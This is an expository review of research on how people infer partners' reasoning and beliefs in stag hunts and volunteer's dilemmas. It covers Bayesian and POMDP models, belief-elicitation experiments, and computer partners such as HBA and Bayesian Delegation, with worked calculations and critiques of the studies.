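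The hunter in the model picks the most probable order and plays one order above it, as though the chance of success were 0.9, rather than averaging over the two orders as in this example. With a threshold of 0.8, this hunter would chase the stag, but a hunter who averaged would not.

If both hunters try to stay one order above each other, their orders rise without end. Yoshida and colleagues prevent this by assuming that each hunter has a bound, K, and gives probability zero to any partner above order K. The hunter then never plays above order K + 1, and takes any partner above order K to be at order K or below.

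In a simulation on the line of sixteen positions, one hunter had K = 4 and the other K = 3. After about twenty moves, the first hunter had correctly inferred that the second was playing at its limit, order 4, and was itself playing at order 5. Each hunter treated the other's order as fixed, although both were changing their own. In simulations where each hunter kept to a fixed order, an observer needed about sixty moves to identify the second hunter's order, because the early moves led towards both the rabbit and the stag.

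### Six people and two computer partners

Six people each played forty rounds, in four blocks of ten, alternating between two computer partners. Agent A went for a rabbit unless both hunters were close to the stag. Agent B chased the stag even when it was near a rabbit. In the model, A plays at order 1 and B at order 5. *Computational and dynamic models in neuroimaging*, a review that describes a test of this model, notes that the subjects were not told their partner was a computer.

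Yoshida and colleagues compared sixteen models of the subjects' moves. In eight, the subject plays at a fixed order, from 1 to 8. In the other eight, the subject keeps estimating the partner's order and responding to it, with a bound K from 1 to 8. The researchers call these theory-of-mind models, after the psychological term for the ability to represent what others want and believe. The theory-of-mind models fitted better as a group. The best of them had K = 5, and the best fixed-order model had order 6.

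The researchers pooled the six subjects' moves, so the estimate of K = 5 describes the group as a whole. They do not report a level for each person, though they show one subject whose estimated order settled one above each agent's, as the model prescribes.

This number is higher than the one and a half to three steps that economists usually find when they fit models of limited reasoning to one-shot games. Yoshida and colleagues say that their orders are not the same as those steps, and suggest that one-shot games give people less reason to plan around a partner. The number also depends on the agents, since nobody needed to play above order 6 when neither agent played above order 5. If agent B had been less advanced, the estimate for the same six people might well have been K = 3.

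High orders are also hard to tell apart. In the game on a line, the value functions are almost identical from the fourth order upwards, so hunters at the fourth and eighth orders would make nearly the same moves. A program that only chases the stag would probably receive a high order too, although it does not reason about anyone. The subjects also seem unlikely to have worked through five or six nested assumptions in the two seconds they had for each move. Most participants in the study by Wilson and colleagues failed at five levels when they had to follow every one.

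Yoshida and colleagues present the model as a way to compare explanations and predict which quantities the brain might encode. They do not claim that people perform these calculations, and they allow that evolution may have tuned people to behave as if they did.

### Adapting without recursion

The better fit of the theory-of-mind models shows that subjects played differently with the two agents. The fixed models could not reproduce this difference because they give the subject one order for all forty rounds. The comparison left out players who adapt but do not reason about the partner's reasoning. Such a player might count how often this partner has gone for the stag. With agent B the count would rise, and the player would chase the stag more often. Game theorists call a version of this rule fictitious play. Yoshida and colleagues mention an earlier brain-imaging study in which fictitious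 play explained people's choices better than simple learning from rewards did, but they did not fit it to their own data.

Caring about the partner can also look like deep reasoning. Yoshida and colleagues prove that any pair of very sophisticated, selfish hunters in equilibrium behaves exactly like some pair of unsophisticated hunters with different payoffs. The unsophisticated hunters ignore each other's goals, but their payoffs make a position that is good for the partner also good for oneself. One can derive these payoffs by working backwards from the sophisticated hunters' values to the rewards that would give an unsophisticated hunter the same values.

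The two pairs differ before they reach equilibrium, because unsophisticated hunters with such payoffs do not adjust their order to a partner. The researchers included the fixed models for this reason. The evidence that subjects adapted counts against a purely prosocial explanation, but not against one in which a prosocial player also keeps a tally.

Pooling the subjects hides any differences between them, and later work suggests that these differences are large. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (2026), Buergi and colleagues found that most people adapt to changes in an opponent's sophistication, but to very different degrees. Their research covered over 550 people, according to the University of Zurich's *Brain Activity Reveals How Well We Mentally Size Up Others*, and used repeated games like rock-paper-scissors. In these competitive games, a player who anticipates an opponent's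 moves wins at the opponent's expense, so people may try harder to work out how an opponent reasons than how a fellow hunter does.

Inferring how deeply a partner reasons may also be a separate ability from reasoning deeply oneself. Yoshida, Dziobek and colleagues (2010), in *Cooperation and heterogeneity of the autistic mind*, found that among autistic participants, difficulty inferring others' depth of reasoning predicted symptom severity, while a reduced ability to plan ahead in steps was associated with general intellectual level.

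### Asking players what they believe

One way around these difficulties is to ask. Neumann, Bengart and Vogt (2023), in *Which Expectations to Follow*, had students in Magdeburg play a stag hunt once and analysed the answers of 142 of them. Two players who both chose the risky action earned 200 points each, and a player who chose it alone earned nothing. The safer action paid 120 if the partner took the risk and 150 if the partner also played safe. A player who gives probability q to the partner's taking the risk should take it too if

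200q ≥ 120q + 150(1 − q), or q ≥ 0.65.

The players also predicted their partner's choice and said how confident they were, which gives a first-order belief. They then predicted what their partner expected them to choose, again stating their confidence, which gives a second-order belief. They earned more for accurate answers. Finally, they chose between pairs of lotteries with the same payoffs as the game but with stated odds, which measured their attitude to risk when no partner was involved.

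Most players (83%) chose the risky action. Their median belief that their partner would also choose it was 0.9, compared with 0.4 among players who chose the safe action. The medians for second-order beliefs were also 0.9 and 0.4. Either type of belief predicted choices well, and accounting for attitudes to risk barely improved the predictions.

However, players did not apply the threshold of 0.65. About 77% of them made the choice that would earn them most given their first-order belief, but predicting the risky action for everybody would have been right more often than predicting choices from the threshold. The coefficients that Neumann and colleagues report imply that a typical player had an even chance of taking the risk at a belief of only about 0.4. This may be partly because people reported less extreme beliefs than they held, a known weakness of this method of rewarding accuracy.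 Players may also have cared about their partner. Someone who valued the partner's points as much as their own would have a threshold of 0.39. The close match may be a coincidence, but concern for a partner could make a player look more trusting.

Players' second-order beliefs (what they thought their partner expected them to do) predicted their choices better than their first-order beliefs (what they thought their partner would do), explaining about 50% of the variation by one measure, compared with 38%. This is odd if players are maximising their earnings, because the partner's expectations then matter only through their effect on what the partner does, which first-order beliefs should already take into account. Neumann and colleagues suggest that people want to do what others expect of them. But players who have just taken the risk of hunting stag, or are about to, may also find it natural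 to say that their partner expects it, in which case the stated belief would be a result of the choice rather than its cause.

The difference in fit is also fragile. Only 24 people played safe, and the two kinds of belief were so correlated (0.81) that the researchers had to test them in separate models. Under the first-order model, one person who played safe despite being certain of the partner would account for more than half of the difference in log-likelihood between the models.

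An experimenter can test whether beliefs affect choices by changing the beliefs. In Jansson and Eriksson's second experiment, 104 students each played under both trust labels, "high" and "low", and knew that the labels were random. When both players knew the partner's label, students chose stag 67% of the time with a "high truster" and 27% of the time with a "low truster". When both players instead knew the student's own label, students chose stag 59% of the time when labeled "high" and 25% of the time when labeled "low".

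Because the labels were random, these large shifts must come from what players expected of each other. Real differences in trust mattered much less. In the first experiment, a questionnaire determined the labels. When players had no reason to think their partner knew their label, high trusters chose stag 49% of the time and low trusters 43%.

We cannot tell from the label effects how many steps of reasoning players took. A label that both players know about can work like the loudspeaker in the butcher and baker experiment, by suggesting "stag" or "hare" to both at once. A player can follow the suggestion without considering what the partner thinks of it. As in the first experiment, even partners with a known "high" label chose stag slightly too rarely to make joining them worthwhile.

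The thresholds in Magdeburg and Sweden were almost the same (0.65 and 0.67), yet 83% took the risk in Magdeburg, compared with 56% of the Swedish students in the second experiment before they received any labels. Payoffs alone are therefore a poor predictor of how willing people are to rely on a partner. A researcher who saw only the choices might conclude that the German students reasoned more deeply, when they may just have been more confident that their partners would take the risk.

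### Risk attitudes that look like depth

Yoshida and colleagues assume that hunters weigh payoffs and probabilities without distortion. Ferreira, Santos and Pequito (2021), in *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination*, dropped this assumption in simulations of a similar game, also with sixteen positions on a line. Their hunters follow cumulative prospect theory, a description of how people choose between gambles. Such hunters judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and replace a probability p with a decision weight. One version of the weight is

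w(p) = exp(−α(−ln p)^δ).

With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the values Ferreira and colleagues use in most of these simulations, a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of about 0.70. In a single choice between a rabbit worth ten points and a stag worth twenty, with nothing for a failed stag hunt, a hunter who doesn't distort probabilities needs to be at least 50% sure that the partner will cooperate. A hunter with these weights needs to be only 24% sure, because a probability of 0.24 gets a weight of about 0.5. To someone who sees only the choices, the second hunter seems to have a reason to expect cooperation.

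In the simulations, several things made the hunters gather at the stag:

| Change to both hunters | Effect |
|---|---|
| Reason at a higher level | More time at the stag |
| Lower the reference point, so that more outcomes count as gains | More time at the stag |
| Care more about later rewards | More time at the stag |
| Value each extra unit of payoff slightly less than the one before | More time at the hares |

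These causes can also produce the same choices. With a reference point of 1, hunters at low levels of reasoning preferred the hares, and hunters at higher levels mostly went for the stag. With a lower reference point, shallow reasoning was enough for hunters to go for the stag. Hunters who cared little about later rewards stayed with the hares. A researcher who fits a model that allows only for differences in depth will therefore mistake differences in optimism or patience for differences in depth.

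Ferreira and colleagues also analyse a one-shot stag hunt, but their conclusion about it is doubtful. They calculate the probability of hunting stag at which stag and hare are equally attractive, and take a higher value to mean better coordination. But that probability is the risk threshold, which is how confident a player must be that their partner will hunt stag before it is worth doing the same. A higher threshold should therefore make coordination harder.

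They had no human data, so their model shows what risk attitudes could do and not what they did in the maze. Two findings limit the worry. A person's attitude to risk is presumably the same with both computer partners, so it could bias the estimate of K but would not by itself make the subjects treat agent A and agent B differently. And in Magdeburg, anyone who overweighted a modest chance of success should have shown it in the lotteries, which had the same payoffs as the game, yet the lottery choices hardly helped to predict who took the risk. That second finding is imprecise, because the estimated effect of risk attitudes was about as large as its standard error. People who needed better odds in the lotteries were also slightly less confident in their partners, so caution may act partly through beliefs. (Neumann and colleagues describe this relation the other way round, but their definition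 of the lottery measure implies this direction.)

Experimenters could add lotteries to the maze game to measure each subject's attitude to risk separately. To rule out the possibility that subjects simply count how often a partner chases the stag, they could use a different pair of computer hunters. Both would chase the stag equally often, but one would do so only when the subject was approaching it and the other would do so at random. A subject who only keeps count would treat them alike, while one who thinks about the partner's reasons could draw the first hunter in by moving towards the stag early.

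*Investigation of autistic traits through strategic decision-making in games with adaptive agents* describes a similar experiment. One computer partner simulated some theory of mind, and another picked its prey at random at the start of each game and stuck to it. People who reported more autistic traits cooperated less than others with the first partner but caught more stags than others with the second. Players did better with the first partner if they could signal their own intentions and read the partner's, but with the second they only needed to notice where it was going.

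## Contributing in an anonymous group with a threshold

People in larger groups often can't follow a partner's every step, as a hunter in the maze could. They see only a total, such as how many colleagues signed up for a shift, and have to guess from it what the others will do next. *Modeling other minds* (Khalvati, Park and colleagues, 2019) proposes that people treat such a group as one average person and keep a Bayesian estimate of how willing that person is to help.

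### The volunteer's dilemma

The game is a volunteer's dilemma, in which a few people must bear a cost for everyone to benefit, and further volunteers add nothing. In each round, five players each receive one unit of money and either contribute it or keep it. If at least k of them contribute, all five earn two more units, including the "free-riders" who kept theirs.

| Earnings in a round | At least k contribute | Fewer than k contribute |
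|---|---|---|
| Contributor | 2 | 0 |
| Free-rider | 3 | 1 |

After each round, players learn how many people contributed but not who. In the experiment, 29 students in Parma each played twelve games of 15 rounds, with a new group for each game. The threshold k was fixed at 2 or 4 for each game, and players knew which. Players believed their partners were other people, but a computer program made the partners' choices, using a formula fitted to human behaviour in an earlier study.

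Participants contributed 33% of the time when the group needed two contributions and 55% when it needed four. Groups succeeded in 87% of rounds with the lower threshold and 36% with the higher one.

A contribution changes the result of a round only if exactly k − 1 of the others contribute, in which case the contributor earns 2 instead of 1. Otherwise, contributing costs one unit. Someone who cares only about this round's earnings should therefore contribute only if the chance of being decisive is above one half.

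Suppose that each of the other four contributes independently with probability r. The chance that exactly m of them do is

P(m) = C(4, m) rᵐ (1 − r)⁴⁻ᵐ,

where C(4, m) is the number of ways to pick m people from four. For k = 2, the chance of being decisive is highest at r = ¼, and for k = 4 at r = ¾. In both cases the maximum is 42%. On these assumptions, contributing never pays within a single round, so a self-interested player needs some other reason to do it.

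### A hidden state and a plan

In the model of Khalvati and colleagues, players contribute because doing so makes the others more willing to contribute later. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes someone who acts repeatedly with only indirect evidence about the state of their situation. The state changes partly in response to their actions. Here the hidden state is r, the average member's probability of contributing. The player goes through four steps.

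1. Start with a prior over r. The model uses a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. They work like counts of contributions and refusals the player has already seen, so the best estimate of r is α/(α + β).
2. Use this belief to work out how likely each number of contributions is in the next round.
3. After the round, multiply both old counts by a decay rate, so that older evidence counts for less. Then add the new contributions to α and the new refusals to β, including the player's own choice.
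4. Choose the action with the highest expected earnings over all remaining rounds, working backwards from the last one and allowing for the effect of each choice on r.

Suppose a player has a decay rate of 0.9 and starts with α = 10 and β = 10, which gives an estimate of 0.5. The player and three of the other four contribute. The new counts are 0.9 × 10 + 4 = 13 and 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, and the estimate rises to 13/23, or 0.57. If the player had kept the money, the counts would be 12 and 11, and the estimate would be 0.52.

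The player therefore expects a single contribution to make the group about four percentage points more willing to contribute. The player assumes that the others see the same totals, update in the same way and adjust their behaviour to match. The expected direction was correct in this experiment, because the program made partners more likely to contribute after the participant had done so.

In the model, when the group needs two contributions, the player free-rides if r looks very low, because success seems hopeless, or very high, because enough others will contribute anyway. When the group needs four, the player free-rides only if r looks too low.

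A player needs many rounds to recover the cost of this kind of influence. For example, a player might have a decay rate of 0.97 and counts that add up to 160, which are typical of the values fitted to participants. If the group needs four contributions and the player estimates r at 0.6, contributing costs about 0.31 units on average in the current round. It raises the estimate of r by 0.6 percentage points, which is worth about 0.02 units in each later round (calculated here from the model's formulas). The player would need about fifteen later rounds to recover the cost, but a game has at most fourteen.

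This helps explain why the model fitted better when Khalvati and colleagues assumed that participants planned for 50 rounds instead of 15. The researchers suggest that people reuse one long-term plan to save effort, or are used to groups that stay together. Similarly, *Unraveling Public Good Games* reports that players did not expect contributions to drop towards the end of a linear game, in which every unit contributed adds a fixed amount to the group's earnings.

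The longer horizon could also compensate for a motive the model omits, such as wanting to do one's share. One could test this with games in which participants cannot influence each other. Each participant in Parma played two extra games without feedback before the main twelve. If participants understood that nobody would see the results, the model predicts that they would never contribute in those games. Khalvati and colleagues left these games out of their analysis.

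### Predicting a game from the other eleven

Khalvati and colleagues compared the POMDP with two simpler models. Q-learning updates a value for each action based on the rewards that action has earned, and picks the action with the higher value. The two-factor model predicts each choice from the player's own previous choice and the number of others who contributed in the previous round. For each player, the researchers fitted the models to eleven games and used them to predict the twelfth.

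| Model | Parameters per person | Correct, games used for fitting | Correct, game left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP | 3 | 84% | 77% |
| Q-learning | 5 | 79% | 73% |
| Two-factor | 3 | 78% | 47% |

The advantage over Q-learning is modest (p = 0.037). The advantage over the two-factor model looks very large, but that model scored below 50%, which is suspicious for a yes-or-no choice. Khalvati and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to the model ignoring k. However, the model also ignored k in the games used for fitting, where it got 78% right, so this cannot explain the drop.

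Their earlier paper, *A Probabilistic Model of Social Decision Making based on Reward Maximization* (2016), includes a stronger competing model. It relies on people's tendency to repeat themselves, predicting each choice from the player's previous choice alone, with separate estimates for the two thresholds. On left-out games, it predicted 71% of choices correctly for k = 2 and 75% for k = 4, compared with 72% and 82% for a version of the POMDP without decay. The POMDP had the harder task, since it also had to predict the first round and did so throughout without using the participant's actual choices. Even so, its advantage came almost entirely from the games that needed four contributions.

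### What the fitted priors say about people

The fitted values of α and β describe what each participant seemed to expect before a game began. Almost everyone's ratio of α to β was between 0.5 and 2, and most people seemed to expect two or three of the other four to contribute in the first round. They would have been confident of success when the group needed two contributions, but most would have put the chance of success below 60% when the group needed four.

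For most participants, α and β added up to between 80 and 240. A full game has only 75 choices, so their expectations about groups in general outweighed what they saw in any particular one. A version of the model that never updates its prior got only 66% of choices right, so what they saw still mattered. *Unraveling Public Good Games* also found that prior beliefs mattered far more than new evidence.

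These beliefs are inferred by fitting the model, not reported by participants. The model assumes that all participants want only money and plan in the same way, so it attributes any difference between them to their priors and decay rates. Five participants free-rode more than 95% of the time whatever the threshold. The model attributes this to particular expectations about the group, but they may have just noticed that free-riding usually pays more. The earlier paper also found that several pairs of α and β often fitted the same person equally well, so their ratio and rough size are more meaningful than the separate values.

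### A second model of the same choices

*Neural computations underlying strategic social decision-making in groups* (Park, Sestito and colleagues, 2019), published six days before *Modeling other minds*, presents a different model of the same experiment. The two papers give the same ethics approval number, and Park and colleagues say that the POMDP study modelled "these behavioral data". Both started with 30 recruits. Khalvati and colleagues dropped one who abandoned the experiment, while Park and colleagues dropped five, because of head movement in the brain scanner or because a questionnaire suggested they doubted that their partners were real. The two papers therefore cannot count as independent evidence about how people play.

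In the social-learning model of Park and colleagues, a player also estimates how likely the average partner is to contribute. After each round, the estimate moves part of the way towards what the partners just did. The player then values contributing at

Q = ωI + (1 − ω)G,

and is more likely to contribute when Q is high. I is the immediate gain from contributing instead of free-riding, and may include some concern for the others' earnings. G depends on how likely the group is to succeed, and shrinks as the rounds run out. The average fitted weight on I was 0.65.

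G is a substitute for planning. It is high whenever the group is likely to succeed, whether or not this player's choice would affect the later rounds, so it does not measure the effect of contributing. The POMDP instead compares the future after contributing with the future after free-riding.

Park and colleagues found that their model fitted better than one with only I, one with only G, and one in which players stop contributing once they have given more than the others. The size of its advantage is hard to judge because they report negative values of the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters, but their formula can produce only positive values for yes-or-no choices.

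The two models differ most in how fast people learn. Suppose someone expects 60% of the others to contribute, keeps their own money and sees only one of the four others contribute. Their estimate falls to about 40% with the average parameters that Park and colleagues report, but only to about 59% with typical parameters from the POMDP. Both models fit reasonably well because they translate beliefs into choices differently, so the choices alone do not show how much the beliefs changed.

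Neither team fitted the other's model, so each favoured its own over a different set of rivals. Khalvati and colleagues wanted to derive behaviour from the single goal of maximising earnings, while Park and colleagues wanted separate quantities to look for in brain scans. Park and colleagues found that activity in different parts of the prefrontal cortex tracked I and G. These findings do not settle which model is right, because Khalvati and colleagues had already found activity in the same scans that tracked the earnings predicted by the POMDP.

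Asking players for their expectations after each round would distinguish the two accounts. Offerman, Sonnemans and Schram (2001) did this with a similar threshold game in *Expectation Formation in Step-Level Public Good Games*. Players' beliefs fitted a simple Bayesian model, with no sign that recent rounds counted for more. This supports the slow learning in the POMDP over the fast learning in the social-learning model. But beliefs developed just as they did in a game against nature, where there is nobody to influence. Offerman and colleagues conclude that strategic considerations played no role in forming these beliefs. This fits poorly with a model whose players expect their own contributions to change the group.

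### What a single mind leaves out

In the published reviews of the earlier paper (NIPS 2016), one reviewer asked why all group members should have the same probability of contributing. Khalvati and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that players cannot tell the others apart. But a player can learn something about the mix of people from the totals alone.

Suppose two groups each need four contributions. Over four rounds, the number of others who contribute is 3, 3, 3, 3 in the first group and 4, 4, 4, 0 in the second. The others contribute 12 times out of 16 in both groups, so the model's player ends up with the same belief about each, apart from the effect of decay. But the player was never decisive in the second group and was decisive in every round in the first, probably because three of the others always contribute and one never does.

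The claim that contributing cannot increase a player's payoff within a single round also depends on this simplification. With three reliable contributors and one reliable free-rider, the average r is 0.75, and the chance of being decisive under the model is 42%. The true chance is 100%, so even a player who doesn't care about future rounds should contribute.

The experiment could not show whether people notice such patterns, because the program gave all four partners the same probability of contributing in each round, so the simplification was correct for them. *Herd Behaviour in Public Goods Games* (2024) models an experiment in which players had more information, because they saw how the whole group's donations were distributed. In the model, players use Bayesian inference to move towards that distribution.

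Modelling the others as a single mind causes more problems when players reason about each other's reasoning. *A Bayesian Theory of Conformity in Collective Decision Making* (Khalvati, Mirbagheri and colleagues, 2019) defines a series of levels of this reasoning. A level-0 player conforms, contributing if the estimate of r is above one half. A level-1 player is the planner described above, who expects the others to conform. A level-2 player expects the others to be planners, and so on. Level 1 was the best fit for almost all of the 29 participants. As the level rises, predicted contributions fall to zero.

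Khalvati and colleagues regard this fall as convergence to an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. There are also equilibria in which exactly k people contribute, because a contributor who stopped would earn 1 instead of 2 and a free-rider who joined in would earn 2 instead of 3. The higher-level players cannot find these equilibria because they expect all four partners to make the same choice. A player's contribution is decisive only if exactly one other person contributes at a threshold of 2, or exactly three others at a threshold of 4. Deep reasoning therefore leads to zero contributions in this model partly because its players cannot take different roles.

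Park and colleagues also found that adding beliefs about beliefs did not improve their model. But their formula, as printed, assumes that partners are more likely to free-ride when their contribution is more likely to be decisive. This seems backwards, so the result is weak evidence about how deeply people reason.

### Free-riding and pure coordination

Greater confidence that others will cooperate always strengthens the case for the risky action in a stag hunt, but it can weaken the case for contributing in a volunteer's dilemma, because a contribution is wasted if enough others contribute anyway. The table gives the chance that a contribution is decisive in a group of five.

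| Chance that each other player contributes | Two needed | Four needed | All five needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 6% |
| 75% | 5% | 42% | 32% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 29% | 66% |

When all five members must contribute, nobody can free-ride on a success, and the game becomes a five-person stag hunt. *An outside individual option increases optimism and facilitates collaboration* (Mori, Hanaki and Kameda, 2024) compared all three thresholds. Its 191 participants played each version once, without feedback. Contributing cost 10 points and success paid everyone 30, so a contribution was worthwhile if it had more than a one-third chance of being decisive.

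Mori and colleagues distinguish two reasons for not contributing: fear that too few others will contribute, and greed when enough others will. They found that the more cooperation people expected, the more they contributed, almost without exception. If greed were important, people who expected a lot of cooperation should have contributed less when the group needed only two contributors. People's expectations of cooperation also predicted their choices better than the chance that their own contribution would be decisive.

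This counts against the part of the POMDP in which optimists free-ride because the group can manage without them. It is not conclusive, because people who have decided to contribute may assume that others will too. But it suggests that many people treat a volunteer's dilemma much like a coordination problem. Many people make a similar mistake in linear games, where free-riding earns a player more whatever the others do. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, 72% of 616 participants wrongly thought that the most profitable choice depended, at least sometimes, on what the others did.

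Fear alone often made groups fail. When all five members had to contribute, about 79% of participants did so. At that rate, only 30% of groups would succeed. Mori and colleagues then let people leave before the groups formed and take a guaranteed 10 points on top of their endowment. Anyone who planned not to contribute was now better off leaving, so joining a group showed that a person meant to contribute. Of the 191 participants, 133 joined, and almost all of them contributed.

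The conformity paper includes another game that is closer to pure coordination. In groups of four or six, 120 people chose between two items, such as an apple and a piece of chocolate, until everyone picked the same one. If they never agreed, they got nothing. People could prefer different items, but nobody could gain from the group's agreement without joining it. The simple conformity rule fitted 83 of the 120 better than the planning model did, whereas the planning model had fitted almost everyone better in the volunteer's dilemma. However, different people played the two games, and those choosing between items did not know how much the others valued each one. Having the same people play with thresholds of four and five would show whether the opportunity to free-ride makes them plan.

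## Computer partners that infer what people will do

A machine that has to work with a stranger could use a model of human coordination to predict what that person will do. A rough model may be good enough to act on, and even a model that fits people's choices well may fail where mistakes do the most harm. Researchers have tested the idea on recorded choices, on visitors to a science exhibition and in simulated kitchens.

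### A simulated partner for the butcher and the baker

Krafft and colleagues simulated a computer that plays the partner's role in the butcher and baker game. The computer assumes that the human follows matched p-belief and takes the action with the higher expected payoff on that assumption. They call this the cognitive strategy and compare it with two simpler rules. Under the private heuristic, the computer takes the risk whenever it knows the price is good. Under the pair heuristic, it takes the risk only when it also knows that the human knows the price is good.

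A success pays 1, a failure pays 0 and the safe action pays p*, so the safe payoff is also the risk threshold. The computer has only the information that the story gives the partner, and the model then implies these chances of success:

- In the private condition, the computer has no news. It gives a good price a probability of 0.25 and expects the human to take the risk 31% of the time if the price is good, so its chance of success is about 0.08.
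- In the secondary condition, it knows the price but not whether the human does, and its chance is 0.375.
- In the tertiary condition, it knows that the human has the price, and its chance is 0.5.
- After a public announcement, it is certain that the human will take the risk.

The cognitive strategy takes the risk in each condition where this chance exceeds p*. The table shows how much more the computer would earn over the four conditions with each strategy than by always playing safe. The figures are calculated here from the rounded shares of people who took the risk (15%, 50%, 50% and 85%). In the last row, the computer takes the risk only after a public announcement, a rule that Krafft and colleagues did not test.

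| Strategy | p* = 0.2 | p* = 0.45 | p* = 0.7 | p* = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive strategy | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Private heuristic | 1.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.88 |
| Pair heuristic | 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.47 |
| Announcement only | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.06 |

This agrees with what Krafft and colleagues report. The private heuristic does well at low risk and the pair heuristic does better at high risk. The cognitive strategy does well at both and earns less than the safe action only when the risk is very high.

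The cognitive strategy's advantage is less impressive than it looks, because above a threshold of one half it does exactly what the announcement rule does, and that rule needs no model of beliefs. A computer that looked up how often people had taken the risk in each condition would do at least as well at every threshold. The simulation could not show the model doing better than this lookup, because Krafft and colleagues scored the computer on the same choices they had used to fit the model. A model of beliefs would be more useful in a situation where nobody had recorded people's choices, such as one where a messenger gets through nine times out of ten.

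The simulation also assumes that people would take the risk equally often at every threshold. The recorded choices come from a game with a threshold of 0.91. The cognitive strategy loses money at that threshold because only 85% of people make hot dogs after an announcement. If only 70% did, as in the later replication, the strategy would start losing money at a threshold of 0.7.

### A list of types and a plan

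A computer that meets the same person repeatedly can learn which of several models fits that person's behavior. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, give the computer a list of types. Each type is a small program that takes past play and returns a probability for each of the partner's possible actions. A type can therefore represent a partner who learns, or one who reasons about the computer. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call their method Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), after the economist John Harsanyi, who introduced types, and the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose equation the computer uses to plan.

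After each round, HBA updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule, as with the bold and cautious types. It then gives each of its own actions a the value

value(a) = Σ P(type | history) × Σ P(b | type, history) × Q(a, b).

The first sum runs over the types and the second over the partner's possible actions b. Q(a, b) is the payoff from that pair of actions plus the discounted value of the best action in the next round. HBA picks the action with the highest value. When it plans ahead, each type reacts to the hypothetical moves, so HBA can account for the chance that a defection today will provoke one tomorrow. But it keeps today's probabilities for the types throughout the plan, so it assigns no value to trying an action just to learn the partner's type.

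If the partner's true type is on the list and stays the same, HBA will eventually predict the partner correctly, and under some further conditions it will play optimally. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy expected people to change their behaviour often, which is a problem for Bayes' rule because it multiplies the probabilities of all the partner's moves so far. If the partner makes a single move that a type would never make, that type's probability falls to zero permanently.

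They therefore replaced the product with a sum that gives recent moves more weight. With the weights they used at the exhibition, a move has no weight after six rounds. If a partner cooperates five times and then defects, the type "always cooperates" scores zero under the ordinary rule but keeps 79% of its maximum score under the new one.

The disadvantage of the weighted sum is that evidence no longer accumulates. If each observed move has a probability of 0.9 under one type and 0.3 under another, five moves favour the first type by 243 to 1 under Bayes' rule. The weighted sum favours it by only 3 to 1, however many moves the computer has seen.

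### Visitors at a science exhibition

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA at the Royal Society's Summer Science Exhibition in 2012. The 427 visitors who took part, with an average age of about 17, each chose one of two games and played two 20-round matches, one against HBA and one against a program that learns how often the visitor takes each action. Visitors did not know which program they were playing.

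In the first game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. HBA's list had five types: one that always cooperates, one that copies the other player's last move (tit for tat), one that retaliates only after two defections in a row, and an optimistic and a pessimistic type that respond to how well cooperation has gone so far.

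In the second game, Rock-Paper-Scissors, the player types included people who copy the computer's last move, people who repeat a move unless it has just lost, and people who avoid their own recent moves.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Rock-Paper-Scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 186 | 241 |
| HBA's average payoff against the other program's | No significant difference | No significant difference |
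| Main difference | Both players cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds in over 28% of games with HBA, and in none with the other program | HBA's winning rate was 53.7%, and the other program's was 44.0% |
| Average time before HBA's most likely type changed | 5.0 rounds | 2.5 rounds |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players together earned significantly more with HBA than with the other program. HBA's own payoffs were about the same, so most of that gain must have gone to the visitors.

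HBA cooperated because it could predict the visitor's response. In the exhibition version, it looked up to ten rounds ahead and gave all its own later moves equal weight. Suppose the visitor is about to cooperate and either plays tit for tat or always cooperates. If HBA cooperates, it earns 3 points this round instead of 5. But if the visitor plays tit for tat, HBA earns an average of 3.5 more points in the next round, because the visitor then cooperates instead of defecting. Cooperating is worthwhile if the probability of tit for tat is above 2/3.5, or about 0.57.

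Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma are not pure coordination games. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, one player's win is the other's loss, so HBA did well by predicting the moves of visitors who would have preferred to be unpredictable. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma comes closer to a coordination game. If players had to choose either tit for tat or constant defection before a 20-round match, they would earn 60 each if both chose tit for tat and 20 each if both chose defection. If only one chose tit for tat, that player would earn 19 and the other would earn 24. This is a kind of stag hunt, with a risk threshold of only 1/37, or about 3%. The exhibition therefore did not test whether HBA can coordinate with people when the risk is substantial.

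The frequent changes of type are also hard to interpret. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy take them as confirmation that people switch between simple strategies. But the figures come from HBA's probabilities, which are based only on the last six rounds. A visitor who followed a single rule missing from the list could produce similar figures.

### Working out who does what in a kitchen

In both of these tests, the partner had only two or three actions to choose from. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues study a richer problem inspired by the video game Overcooked. Two or three computer cooks, who cannot communicate, move around a small grid kitchen and have to chop tomatoes and lettuce, put them on a plate and deliver the dish. They can work on different sub-tasks, or together on the same one if, for example, only one cook can reach the tomatoes and only another can reach the knife.

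Each cook runs a method called Bayesian Delegation. The hypotheses are allocations, which say who is doing which sub-task. With two cooks and two sub-tasks there are four of them, including the two in which both cooks do the same thing. The method has four steps:

1. Start with a prior that favours allocations the cooks can complete quickly, and rules out sub-tasks that they can't start yet.
2. After every move, raise the probability of each allocation under which that move was sensible. The method assumes that cooks choose moves by a softmax rule, so a step away from the knife is unlikely, but not impossible, for someone who is about to chop.
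3. Take the most probable allocation and do your own part in it.
4. If the allocation puts the cooks on different sub-tasks, plan a path around the others. If it puts them on the same one, work out the best joint plan as though you controlled everyone, then carry out your share of it.

A cook ignores what it privately knows about its own intentions when it updates these probabilities. It judges its own moves as an outside observer would. All the cooks therefore work from the same public record and usually arrive at similar beliefs, without having to represent what each thinks that the others think. (The match is not perfect, because each cook's planning involves some randomness.)

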